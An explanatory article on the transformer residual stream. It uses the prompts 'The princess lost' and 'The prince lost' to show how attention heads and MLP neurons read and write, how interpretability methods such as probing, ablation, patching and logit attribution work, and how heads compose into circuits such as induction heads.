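# The residual stream in transformers: how layers share information, and how a pronoun's gender is carried forward

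## The transformer as a running sum

The residual stream is the running total inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) and adds it to the total. Every later layer takes its input from that total. Explaining how a language model got from a prompt to its next word therefore involves working out what the total contains at some depth, which layer put it there, and which layers use it.

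Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran the prompt "The princess lost" through a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model gave the continuation "her" a probability of 0.586. On "The prince lost", it gave "his" a probability of 0.512. The prompts differ only in their second word, so the princess's gender must still be available in some form when the model reaches "lost" and predicts the next word.

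A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this prompt has three. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Some models add a second vector, the positional embedding, which depends only on the token's position. The layers then update these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information to the current position from that position and earlier ones, followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network"), which processes each position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the vector at that position and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score,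 or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

### The equation

Pick one position. Write e for its token embedding, p for its positional embedding (zero where the model has none), aₖ for the summed outputs of the attention heads in layer k, and mₖ for the output of that layer's MLP. Layer k then does this to the stream x:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

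Starting from x₀ = e + p and going through n layers gives

xₙ = e + p + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the same decomposition to single heads, because each aₖ is a sum over the heads in its layer. If attention outputs are not split by head, a four-layer model without positional embeddings adds nine vectors at each position: the embedding, four attention outputs and four MLP outputs.

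The equation follows from the network's design rather than from experiment, so it is exact for models of any size. Heads and neurons compute nonlinear functions internally, but their outputs are added to the stream. The equation also holds regardless of the precise wiring inside a layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same additive structure in current models, including some, such as PaLM, in which the MLP layer takes its input from the stream as it was before that layer's attention heads added anything. This changes what mₖ is, but it is still added to the stream in the same way.

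The terms in the equation depend on each other. The MLP in layer 3 computes m₃ from the total at that point, which includes a₁, so removing a₁ would generally change m₃ too. The terms also can't be recovered from the total alone, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same xₙ. A researcher who wants the actual terms has to record each component's output while the model runs.

The unembedding is a linear map, so the split extends to the logits. To get the logit of "her", the model multiplies the final stream by one column of the unembedding matrix, which gives the same result as multiplying each term of the sum by that column and adding the results. Each head, each MLP layer and the embedding therefore contributes separately to the logit of "her". (Most current models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, which multiplies every contribution by the same factor.) Loftus,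 Ripa and Troitskii (2024) conclude from this in *Formulation*, their course notes on transformer notation, that the stream can be viewed in terms of logits at any depth, not only at the end.

### One stream per position

Each token has its own residual stream, so the phrase "the residual stream" is a little misleading. "The princess lost" has three streams, each with its own running total, and the equation holds for each of them separately. The model predicts the word after "lost" from the stream at "lost" alone. That stream starts as the embedding of "lost", which is the same vector whether the subject is "princess" or "prince".

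*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with a transformer that has no layers. It goes straight from embedding to unembedding, so its prediction can depend only on the current token, and the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At "lost", it would produce the same probabilities whether the earlier word was "princess" or "prince". Adding MLP layers wouldn't help, since they work on one position at a time. Only attention heads take input from other positions. So if the preference for "her" depends on the word "princess", the architecture implies that some attention head must have copied information from the position of "princess" to the position of "lost".

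Information can therefore travel in two ways. It can be carried across depth, staying in the stream at one position from an earlier layer to a later one. This happens without any component acting, because information stays in the sum unless a later component adds something that cancels it. Information can also move between positions when an attention head copies it from one token's stream into another's. This movement only goes forward through the text, because heads in these models take input only from the current position and earlier ones.

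In the princess prompt, the embedding or an early layer adds information about gender to the stream at "princess". The information stays there until an attention head in some layer moves it to "lost". The stream at "lost" then carries it up to the unembedding, perhaps with further processing on the way. The architecture doesn't determine where the move happens, which could be anywhere from the first layer to the last. The earlier it happens, the more layers the information spends at "lost" rather than at "princess".

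The usual phrase, "carry forward", blurs the difference between moving information from one token position to another and passing it from layer to layer. Braun and colleagues, for example, describe a pathway that carries "femaleness" forward in time, meaning from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Where the idea came from

The additive design comes from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks worse even on the training images, so overfitting couldn't be the reason. On the ImageNet benchmark, their ordinary 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one with 18 layers. In principle, the deeper network could have imitated the shallower one by letting its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.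 They made each block output y = F(x) + x, which passes the input x through by default, so the block's layers only have to learn the change F. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88%.

Kaiming He and colleagues stressed that their shortcuts are never closed, unlike those in the earlier "highway networks", where learned gates could shut off the old signal. But they applied a nonlinear function after each addition, so the running total in their image networks is not a plain sum.

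When Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), they put the same kind of shortcut around every stage. Each stage outputs LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range, and in this design it acts on the sum after every addition. The plain-sum equation is therefore not exact for the original transformer, or for BERT, an influential 2018 language model that has the same order of operations according to *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts this order with the one newer implementations had adopted by then, which normalises the input of each stage and leaves the sum alone. The equation holds for this second arrangement, which Liang and colleagues describe as the modern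 one.

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes the stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final unembedding to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives next-token probabilities at every depth. In GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, these often made sense well before the last layer and gradually approached the final prediction. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. All layers add to the same vector space, but the middle layers can store information along directions that the unembedding doesn't turn into meaningful predictions. This seems to happen in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models. The paper also warns that a feature may be represented differently at different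 depths even where the lens appears to work, and it proposes a "tuned" lens with a learned correction for each layer.

The logit lens can also miss information like the princess's gender, because the stream at "princess" could hold "female" in a form that later heads can use but that doesn't make any particular word more likely to come next.

Elhage and colleagues built a general account of transformers around the running sum. They called the vectors the "residual stream" rather than the usual "embeddings", partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens, which the word "embedding" hides. They think of the stream as a communication channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself". The stream does indeed do no processing, because layers only add to it. Calling it a communication channel is a good interpretation, but one has to check case by case whether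 a particular later layer uses what a particular earlier layer wrote. They worked out the account on toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3, released a year and a half earlier, had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. The stream is a running sum in both, but findings about what individual heads do might not carry over to larger models with MLP layers.

### Normalisation before each read

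A component "reads" from the stream by taking input through a fixed linear map, and "writes" to it by adding an output vector. In current models, the stream is copied and rescaled before each read. The component reads from the rescaled copy, and the stream itself stays unscaled.

LayerNorm makes the copy by subtracting the average of the vector's entries from each entry, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned offset. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead; Ferrando and colleagues give Llama 2 as an example. The subtraction, gains and offsets are the same operations for every input, so an analyst can fold them into the component's own input weights without disturbing the linear picture. The division can't be folded in this way, because its size depends on what the stream contains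 at that moment.

A component receives the direction of the stream but not its length, so doubling every number in the stream leaves the next component's input unchanged. The effect of a piece of information therefore depends on its size relative to everything else in the total, which has consequences for information written many layers earlier.

The division also complicates breaking logits down into contributions from each component. The contributions add up exactly if one uses the divisor from the actual run, but changing one component's output also changes the divisor, which slightly changes all the other contributions. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable weight on every path that passes through it, and concede that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

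### Four ways of looking inside

If the stream at "lost" contains the princess's gender, that information came from some term in the sum. The equation doesn't show which term, or whether any later component uses the information. Researchers mostly rely on four methods to find out.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal vectors. For gender, one could run the model on many sentences, save the stream at the verb, label each vector by the gender of the subject, fit a linear classifier on some of the vectors and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the information is present and that a simple function can extract it. A linear probe also yields a candidate direction in the stream, along which it separates male from female. But Ferrando and colleagues note that this is a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe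 may also have learned the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the vector. Some researchers check for this by training the same probe on randomised labels. If it does well on those too, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the vectors encode gender.

Ablation goes further by intervening on the model. The experimenter removes a component's output, replacing it with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with the output from one other input, and looks at how the prediction changes. Zeros are the crudest choice because the later layers have never received a total that lacks this component entirely, so a collapse in the prediction may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the component's role. The other two replacements stay closer to values the model normally produces.

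If ablating a component worsens the prediction of "her", the component mattered on that prompt. If the prediction doesn't change, we can conclude much less, because another head may do the same job, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Early studies found that a sizeable share of a model's attention heads could be removed without hurting its performance much, but this is little evidence that those heads did nothing. Braun and colleagues point out that an output can stay intact when two components are removed together but not when either is removed alone, as would happen if the two cancel each other out. Testing components one by one, or all at once, can therefore give the wrong list of what matters.

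Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a different input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Putting an MLP output from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Because the replacement comes from a matched prompt, patching can target one difference at a time better than ablation can. Putting a value from the prince run into the princess run tests whether the swap removes the preference for "her", while the reverse swap tests whether the value from the princess run is enough to produce it.

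We can predict two results of patching the princess prompt without running an experiment. If we replace the stream at "princess" with the one from "prince" before the first layer, the model computes the answer for "The prince lost", because the prompts differ only in that word. If we replace it after the last layer, the prediction at "lost" cannot change, because no attention heads remain to move information from one position to another. The effect disappears at some depth between these two, where the gender has finished moving, and we need an experiment to find that depth.

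Patching the whole vector swaps everything that differs between the two runs, and a prince and a princess differ in more than their pronouns. Experimenters can instead patch a single direction by replacing only the part of the vector that lies along it. This is more specific but also riskier, because the model might never produce the mixed vector by itself, and later components may respond to it in ways that have little to do with their normal role.

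Attribution assigns each component a share of the output without changing anything in the model. The simplest version, direct logit attribution, is the split of the logits described above, in which a component's output is multiplied by the unembedding column for "her". This works best on the difference between two logits, "her" minus "his", because softmax ignores any amount that all logits share. A head that adds 2 to both logits therefore doesn't affect the choice between the two words.

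Direct attribution is exact, but it measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits. It misses the component's effects through later components, and it doesn't predict what an ablation would do. In an invented example, "her" leads "his" by 3.0 logits, and one head directly contributes 2.0 of them. Ablating that head might reduce the lead by only 0.6, to 2.4, because later MLP layers would receive a different input and contribute more. The 0.6 includes this compensation, whereas the 2.0 counts only what the head added directly in the original run.

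Researchers often use gradients to measure connections between components inside the network. They measure how sensitive one component is to a tiny change in another, then multiply by how strongly the other was active. A linear approximation of this kind can score every connection in a model with two forward runs and one backward run, whereas patching needs a separate run for each connection. But a gradient captures only the effect of small changes around one particular input. Braun and colleagues, who use gradients for their own maps of the princess prompt, warn that this is a particular problem for attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change barely affects where it attends, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head completely.

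## How attention heads and MLP layers read and write

In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head has four weight matrices, which are fixed after training. W_Q, W_K and W_V each read the stream's 768 numbers and turn them into 64. W_O turns 64 numbers back into the 768 that the head writes to the stream.

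### Where a head reads

A head working at "lost" multiplies the stream there by W_Q, which gives a vector of 64 numbers, the query. It also multiplies the stream at every position up to and including "lost" by W_K, which gives one key per position. The score of a position is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of the head's width (√64 = 8). The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

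Write xᵢ for the stream at the position where the head writes and xⱼ for the stream at a position it might read from, both after normalisation. The score is

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √64 = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √64, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The product W_QK, the head's QK matrix, is 768 by 768. Each entry determines how much one stream coordinate at the writing position, combined with one at the position being read, raises or lowers the score. The matrix needn't be symmetric, so a head can give a high score when the current token is a verb and the earlier one a noun, and no score when the two are swapped.

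The QK matrix is useful for analysis but impractical for running a model. It has 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. Elhage and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of products like this one, but call computing with them "horribly inefficient".

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it always reads from somewhere, even when no earlier token matches its query. In that case, it writes almost nothing only if what it copies is close to zero.

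Models differ in how position affects the attention score. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding to the stream, so its QK matrices can respond to position as they would to anything else there. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which add nothing to the stream and instead rotate the queries and keys. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the rotary score as a query times a rotation times a key, where the rotation depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A head that uses rotary embeddings therefore has, in effect, a different QK matrix for each distance.

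### What a head copies

The attention weights only determine where the head reads. To get the content, the head multiplies the stream at each position by W_V, which gives a value vector of 64 numbers. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at "lost". Writing Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight, the head's output at position i is

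Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_OV is the head's OV matrix. It takes a stream vector at one position and returns the vector that the head would write elsewhere if it put all its attention on that position. (These formulas leave out biases, the constant vectors that some models add at each step.)

An attention head mixes information across positions using attention weights, which it computes afresh for every prompt, and transforms the content of each vector using the OV matrix, which is the same for every prompt. To illustrate this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, its logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because a head's only nonlinear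 step is computing the attention weights.

This separation can cause errors, which Elhage and colleagues saw frequently in models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends only on the word being attended to.

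Many heads write roughly what they read. One way to detect this copying is to combine the OV matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices, giving a matrix that maps tokens to logits. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that attending to some group of tokens raises the logits of the same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were mostly copying. Elhage and colleagues treat the measure as good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

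An attention head can copy a word's grammatical features without repeating the word. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They mention these heads only in passing, but a head of this type would suit the princess prompt, because reading "princess" would lead it to make "her" more likely without making "princess" itself more likely.

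### Heads in one layer add their outputs

Most descriptions of attention, including the original transformer paper, present the heads of a layer as writing together. The model stacks the 12 averaged value vectors into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single output matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns. This is the same calculation as the one above, because the matrix consists of the heads' 12 separate W_O matrices placed side by side. Each W_O matrix has 64 columns and multiplies only the numbers from its own head, and the product is the sum of the 12 results.

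The heads of a layer work in parallel. They all read the same stream, and none can use another's output, which is available only to later components. Heads can still share a job. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may ignore a token because another head attends to it and does what is needed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the attention matrices of their four-layer model into simpler pieces with specific roles, and these pieces typically spanned several heads. A model may well spread the work of moving the gender over several heads too, though it is convenient to describe the circuit as if one head did it.

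### Why a head touches only a small subspace

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. W_OV has 768 rows and columns, but it first reduces its input to 64 numbers, so its rank is at most 64. The same limit applies to W_QK.

The limit applies to both reading and writing. W_V maps at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions to zero, so if two stream vectors differ only in those dimensions, the head copies the same information from both. All of a head's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream. Queries and keys have their own subspaces of the same size, which needn't overlap with the one for values. Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio of head width to stream width between about 1/10 and 1/100, so in many models a head reads from and writes to an even smaller share of the stream than in GPT-2 small.

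A head can use only a limited number of directions, but training can orient them in any way. Sixty-four dimensions are more than enough to represent gender, plurality and tense. But if the direction that stores the princess's gender is among those that W_V maps to zero, the head can't copy it, however strongly it attends to "princess". High attention to a word is therefore weak evidence about what information the head copied. Ferrando and colleagues, comparing ways to measure how much one token contributes to another, similarly note that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

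Twelve heads with 64 dimensions each could together cover all 768 dimensions of the stream, but in practice their subspaces overlap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million output vectors for each type of layer and measured how evenly they spread over the dimensions. Their measure, the effective rank, equals the full dimension if the vectors vary equally in all directions and falls as the variation concentrates in a few. The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60% of the stream's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream itself. They found the same gap in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

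Effective rank also falls when some directions vary only a little, so a value of 60% doesn't mean that attention never writes to the other 40%. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested how many dimensions matter for prediction. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the attention output and then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the directions that varied most. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions recovered over 99% of the lost performance. For MLP outputs, the same recovery took 95.3% of the dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the concentration in attention outputs to the output matrices, which further compress the heads' combined results.

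### A neuron reads one direction and writes another

An MLP layer does its work through neurons. Each neuron u has a read direction rᵤ and a write direction wᵤ, both with as many entries as the stream has dimensions. It takes the dot product of rᵤ with the stream, passes the resulting number through a nonlinear function g, and adds wᵤ multiplied by the outcome. Leaving out biases again, the whole layer writes

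m(x) = Σᵤ g(rᵤ · x) wᵤ

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which makes 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron writes along only one direction, but with so many neurons, it isn't surprising that MLP outputs fill the stream more evenly than attention outputs do. Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, which read two directions and multiply the results, but each still writes along a single direction.

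The function g is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smoother version of it. Without g, the sum would collapse into one fixed matrix, so the layer could only compute a linear map. With g, a neuron can respond only when two features are both present. Suppose a neuron adds up a "female" feature and a "verb" feature, each of strength 1, and subtracts 1.5. It gets 0.5 when both are present and writes to the residual stream, but when only one is present it gets −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. No OV matrix can do this, because a linear map's response to two features together is always the sum of its responses to each.

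The same property makes MLP layers harder to analyse. Researchers can multiply a head's matrices together and study the product, but a neuron's effect depends on whether its input is above or below the threshold on a given prompt. Elhage and colleagues built their account on attention-only models partly because they made much less progress with neurons. The neurons they could interpret were mostly about 5% of the way through the network and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

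Many papers call a neuron's read direction its "key" and its write direction its "value", terms unrelated to the keys and values in attention. This usage comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which showed that the MLP formula is almost identical to that of a neural memory, an earlier type of network that compares an input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The only difference is that a neural memory applies softmax to the matches, so increasing the weight on one value reduces the weight on the others, while any number of MLP neurons can be active at once. The paper also conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. Although the formula is exact, this interpretation needs evidence for each neuron.

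An MLP layer can't move information between positions because the only stream vector in its formula is the one at the current position. If two prompts give the same vector at "lost", the MLP writes the same output there, even if the vectors at other positions differ.

MLP layers can still respond to context if attention has already brought it to the right position. In the third of their model's four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found a rank-one piece of an MLP's input matrix (a single read direction, much like a neuron's) that responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation was above 12 at "do" and at the first "like", which is a verb, but only 2.9 at the second "like", which is not. Both occurrences of "like" start from the same embedding, so apart from any information about position, the difference must come from what attention heads had added to the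 two streams by then.

### A worked example with four axes

An invented model with a four-dimensional stream is small enough to calculate by hand. Its axes stand for noun, gender (positive for female, negative for male), transitive verb, and pronoun expected. The embedding of "princess" is (1, 2, 0, 0), which represents a noun that is female with strength 2. The embedding of "lost" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The model has one head and one neuron, and the example ignores the word "The".

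The head is one dimension wide, so its queries, keys and values are single numbers. W_Q reads the verb axis, which makes the query at "lost" equal to 1. W_K reads the noun axis and multiplies it by 2.2, so the key is 2.2 at "princess" and 0 at "lost". Multiplying the query by each key and dividing by √1 gives scores of 2.2 for "princess" and 0 for "lost". Since e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1, softmax gives "princess" a weight of 0.9 and "lost" a weight of 0.1.

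W_V reads the gender axis, so the values are 2 at "princess" and 0 at "lost". Their weighted average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. W_O writes this number on the gender axis, and the stream at "lost" becomes (0, 1.8, 1, 0). The head uses the noun axis to find "princess" but copies only the gender value, so it doesn't mark "lost" as a noun.

The head also runs at "princess", where it can attend only to "princess" itself, so it adds another 2 to the gender axis. This doesn't affect the prediction after "lost", because the model has no later attention layer to read the change.

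The neuron then reads a value of 1 from the verb axis. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the neuron adds 1 × (0, 0, 0, 3), which represents the expectation that a pronoun follows a transitive verb.

| Stream at "lost" | Noun | Gender | Transitive verb | Pronoun expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the head | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| After the neuron | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |

The unembedding has one vector per word in a three-word vocabulary: (0, 1, 0, 1) for "her", (0, −1, 0, 1) for "his" and (0, 0, 2, 0) for "the". Taking dot products with the final stream gives the logits:

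- her: 1.8 + 3 = 4.8
- his: −1.8 + 3 = 1.2
- the: 2 × 1 = 2

Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.92, 0.03 and 0.06. The other rows below show the results of removing one component at a time, or of changing the subject to "prince", which has the embedding (1, −2, 0, 0).

| Run | her | his | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, "princess" | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Without the head | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
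| Without the neuron | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Full model, "prince" | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Without the head, the final stream is (0, 0, 1, 3) and the logits are 3 for "her", 3 for "his" and 2 for "the". Both pronouns still score above "the", but they tie because the gender information is missing. Without the neuron, the stream contains the gender but not the signal that a pronoun is likely, so "the" has the highest logit. Switching to "prince" changes only the sign of what the head copies. The attention weights stay the same because they depend on the noun axis.

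The logit of "her" exceeds that of "his" by 3.6. Direct logit attribution assigns all of this difference to the head, which adds 1.8 to the logit of "her" and subtracts 1.8 from that of "his". The neuron adds 3 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the difference. Ablating the head also reduces the difference by 3.6. The two methods agree here because the neuron doesn't read from the gender axis.

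The example imitates two pathways that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their model. One moves "femaleness" from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb. In their model, though, attention seems to go to the previous token, whether or not it is a noun.

### What the example leaves out

The example has no normalisation. Suppose we add RMSNorm just before the unembedding, with all gains equal to 1. The root mean square of the final stream is about 1.82, so RMSNorm divides every logit by 1.82, and the probability of "her" falls from 0.92 to 0.74. The gender axis now adds 0.99 to the logit of "her" instead of 1.8. If we remove the neuron, the divisor drops to 1.03 and the gender axis adds 1.75. The neuron therefore weakens the effect of gender without writing on the gender axis, because it makes the rest of the stream larger.

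The example also gives every feature its own axis. A real model probably represents far more features than its stream has dimensions, which is possible if it stores them along nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes reading noisy. If an unrelated feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the gender direction, and the feature is present with strength 5, a component that reads gender picks up an extra 0.5, a quarter of what "princess" provides. Superposition is still a hypothesis about trained models. Many methods for finding features assume it, but Wang and colleagues point out that the success of these methods doesn't test it directly.

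Finally, real features have no reason to line up with the stream's coordinates. Rotating the stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. Neurons are different, because g acts on each neuron's number separately, and a rotation that mixed those numbers before g would change the result. This gives researchers some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something, but individual stream coordinates have no such argument in their favour. (A few coordinates do stand out in trained models. In GPT-2, according to Richard Wang, numbers 138 and 447 have the largest typical values.)

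In the example, we can rotate the gender and pronoun axes by 45 degrees. The final stream's coordinates then change from 1.8 and 3 to about 3.39 and 0.85, and neither new number is the gender value. The unembedding vector for "her" lies along one of the new axes and the vector for "his" along the other, so we could equally well label them "evidence for her" and "evidence for his". The logits are still 4.8, 1.2 and 2. The model's computation is the same under both descriptions, so a researcher who claims it has a gender direction needs evidence about which directions its components read and write.

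## What makes two layers connected

All layers add to the same stream, but each picks up only what lies along its own read directions. Whether one component's output reaches another therefore depends on how much the first one's write directions overlap with the second one's read directions. The product of the first one's write matrix and the second one's read matrix measures this overlap.

### Virtual weights

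Suppose an early component writes Wz to the stream, where W is its write matrix and z holds the numbers it computed internally. Call the rest of the stream s. A later component with read matrix R then takes in

R(s + Wz) = Rs + RWz

The term RWz is everything the later component receives directly from the early one, as if a matrix RW connected the two without a stream. Elhage and colleagues call RW the virtual weights between the components. RW follows exactly from the sum, though the model never computes it. It does not depend on the number of layers in between, because those layers only add terms to s.

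The invented stream with four axes (noun, gender, transitive verb, pronoun expected) shows when the product vanishes. Take a writer that puts its first internal number on the gender axis and its second on the pronoun axis. With semicolons between rows, its write matrix is

W = [0 0; 1 0; 0 0; 0 1]

A component that reads the noun and verb axes has R = [1 0 0 0; 0 0 1 0], so RW = [0 0; 0 0], and it receives nothing, however large the writer's numbers are. A component that reads the gender and verb axes has R = [0 1 0 0; 0 0 1 0], so RW = [1 0; 0 0], and it receives all of the first number and none of the second. A component that reads a single direction halfway between noun and gender has R = [0.71 0.71 0 0], so RW = [0.71 0], and it receives 71% of the first number.

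Each entry of RW is the dot product of one read direction and one write direction, so RW is zero only if every read direction is perpendicular to every write direction. When researchers say that two components communicate only if their subspaces overlap, they mean that the subspaces can't be perpendicular, though they needn't have a direction in common.

For two neurons, RW is a single number, the dot product of the later neuron's read direction and the earlier one's write direction. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later MLP layer, and each layer has 3,072 neurons, so there are about 623 million of these numbers.

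Normalisation complicates this slightly. Richard Wang points out that dividing by the stream's size scales all of a component's inputs equally, so the same earlier components still matter most to that component. But a path through several layers is scaled by a different factor at each step, so its total strength varies from prompt to prompt.

### Three ways for heads to compose

An attention head reads from the residual stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, after the query, key and value. In the products below, the matrix on the left belongs to the later head, and W_OV, on the right, belongs to the earlier one.

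| Composition | Where the earlier head's output enters | Virtual weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | At the position where the later head writes | W_QKᵀ W_OV | Where the later head attends |
| Key | At the positions it can attend to | W_QK W_OV | Where the later head attends |
| Value | At the positions it can attend to | W_OV W_OV | What the later head copies |

The first two products come from the formula for the attention score, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. If we split both stream vectors into the earlier head's output and everything else, the score becomes a sum of four terms. One doesn't involve the earlier head, one has its output only in the query, one has it only in the key, and one has it in both. Wang proves that the last term is zero if either the query or the key connection is zero, so the table doesn't need a separate entry for it.

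V-composition is simpler than Q- and K-composition. If one head copies information from a first token to a second, and a later head copies it from the second to a third, the pair acts like a single head that copies from the first to the third. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their patterns. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token give a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attended two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head because they change the attention pattern.

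### Induction heads

The best-known example of composition is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose a prompt reads "The princess lost her crown. The princess". A good guess for the next word is "lost", because that word followed "princess" the first time.

In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token. At "lost", it reads "princess" and writes that word's identity into the stream. The stream at "lost" now contains two words in different subspaces, "lost" from its own embedding and "princess" from the head. At the second "princess", the query of a head in the second layer represents "princess", and its keys come from the subspace in which the first head wrote. The key at "lost" matches the query, so this second head attends to "lost". Its values come from the subspace that holds the token's own identity, so it copies "lost"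 and raises that word's logit.

Heads like the second one are called induction heads. They depend on K-composition, because the match uses information that an earlier head put into the keys. A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at "lost" contains only information about "lost" and perhaps the word's position. A head that matches "princess" with "princess" would therefore attend to the earlier "princess" rather than to the word after it.

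Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The only substantial composition they measured was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. They later corrected the figure showing these measurements because of a bug in their code. They also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together was no help. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence.

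The weights gave further support. An induction head needs a QK path that matches a token with itself and an OV matrix that copies, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by these two properties and found the induction heads in the extreme corner where both are positive. They report that larger models also build induction heads from K-composition with a previous-token head.

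### Measuring the fit between two components

Comparing millions of pairs requires one number per pair. Wang uses the coupling coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms removes the overall size of the two matrices, so C measures only how well they fit. For pairs of heads, it is the same score that Elhage and colleagues used to measure composition.

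C is 0 when RW is zero. It is 1 only if the reader and the writer each use a single direction and those directions are the same. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the write direction and the read direction. For larger matrices, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the reader's directions and the writer's, with more weight on the directions that each matrix uses more strongly.

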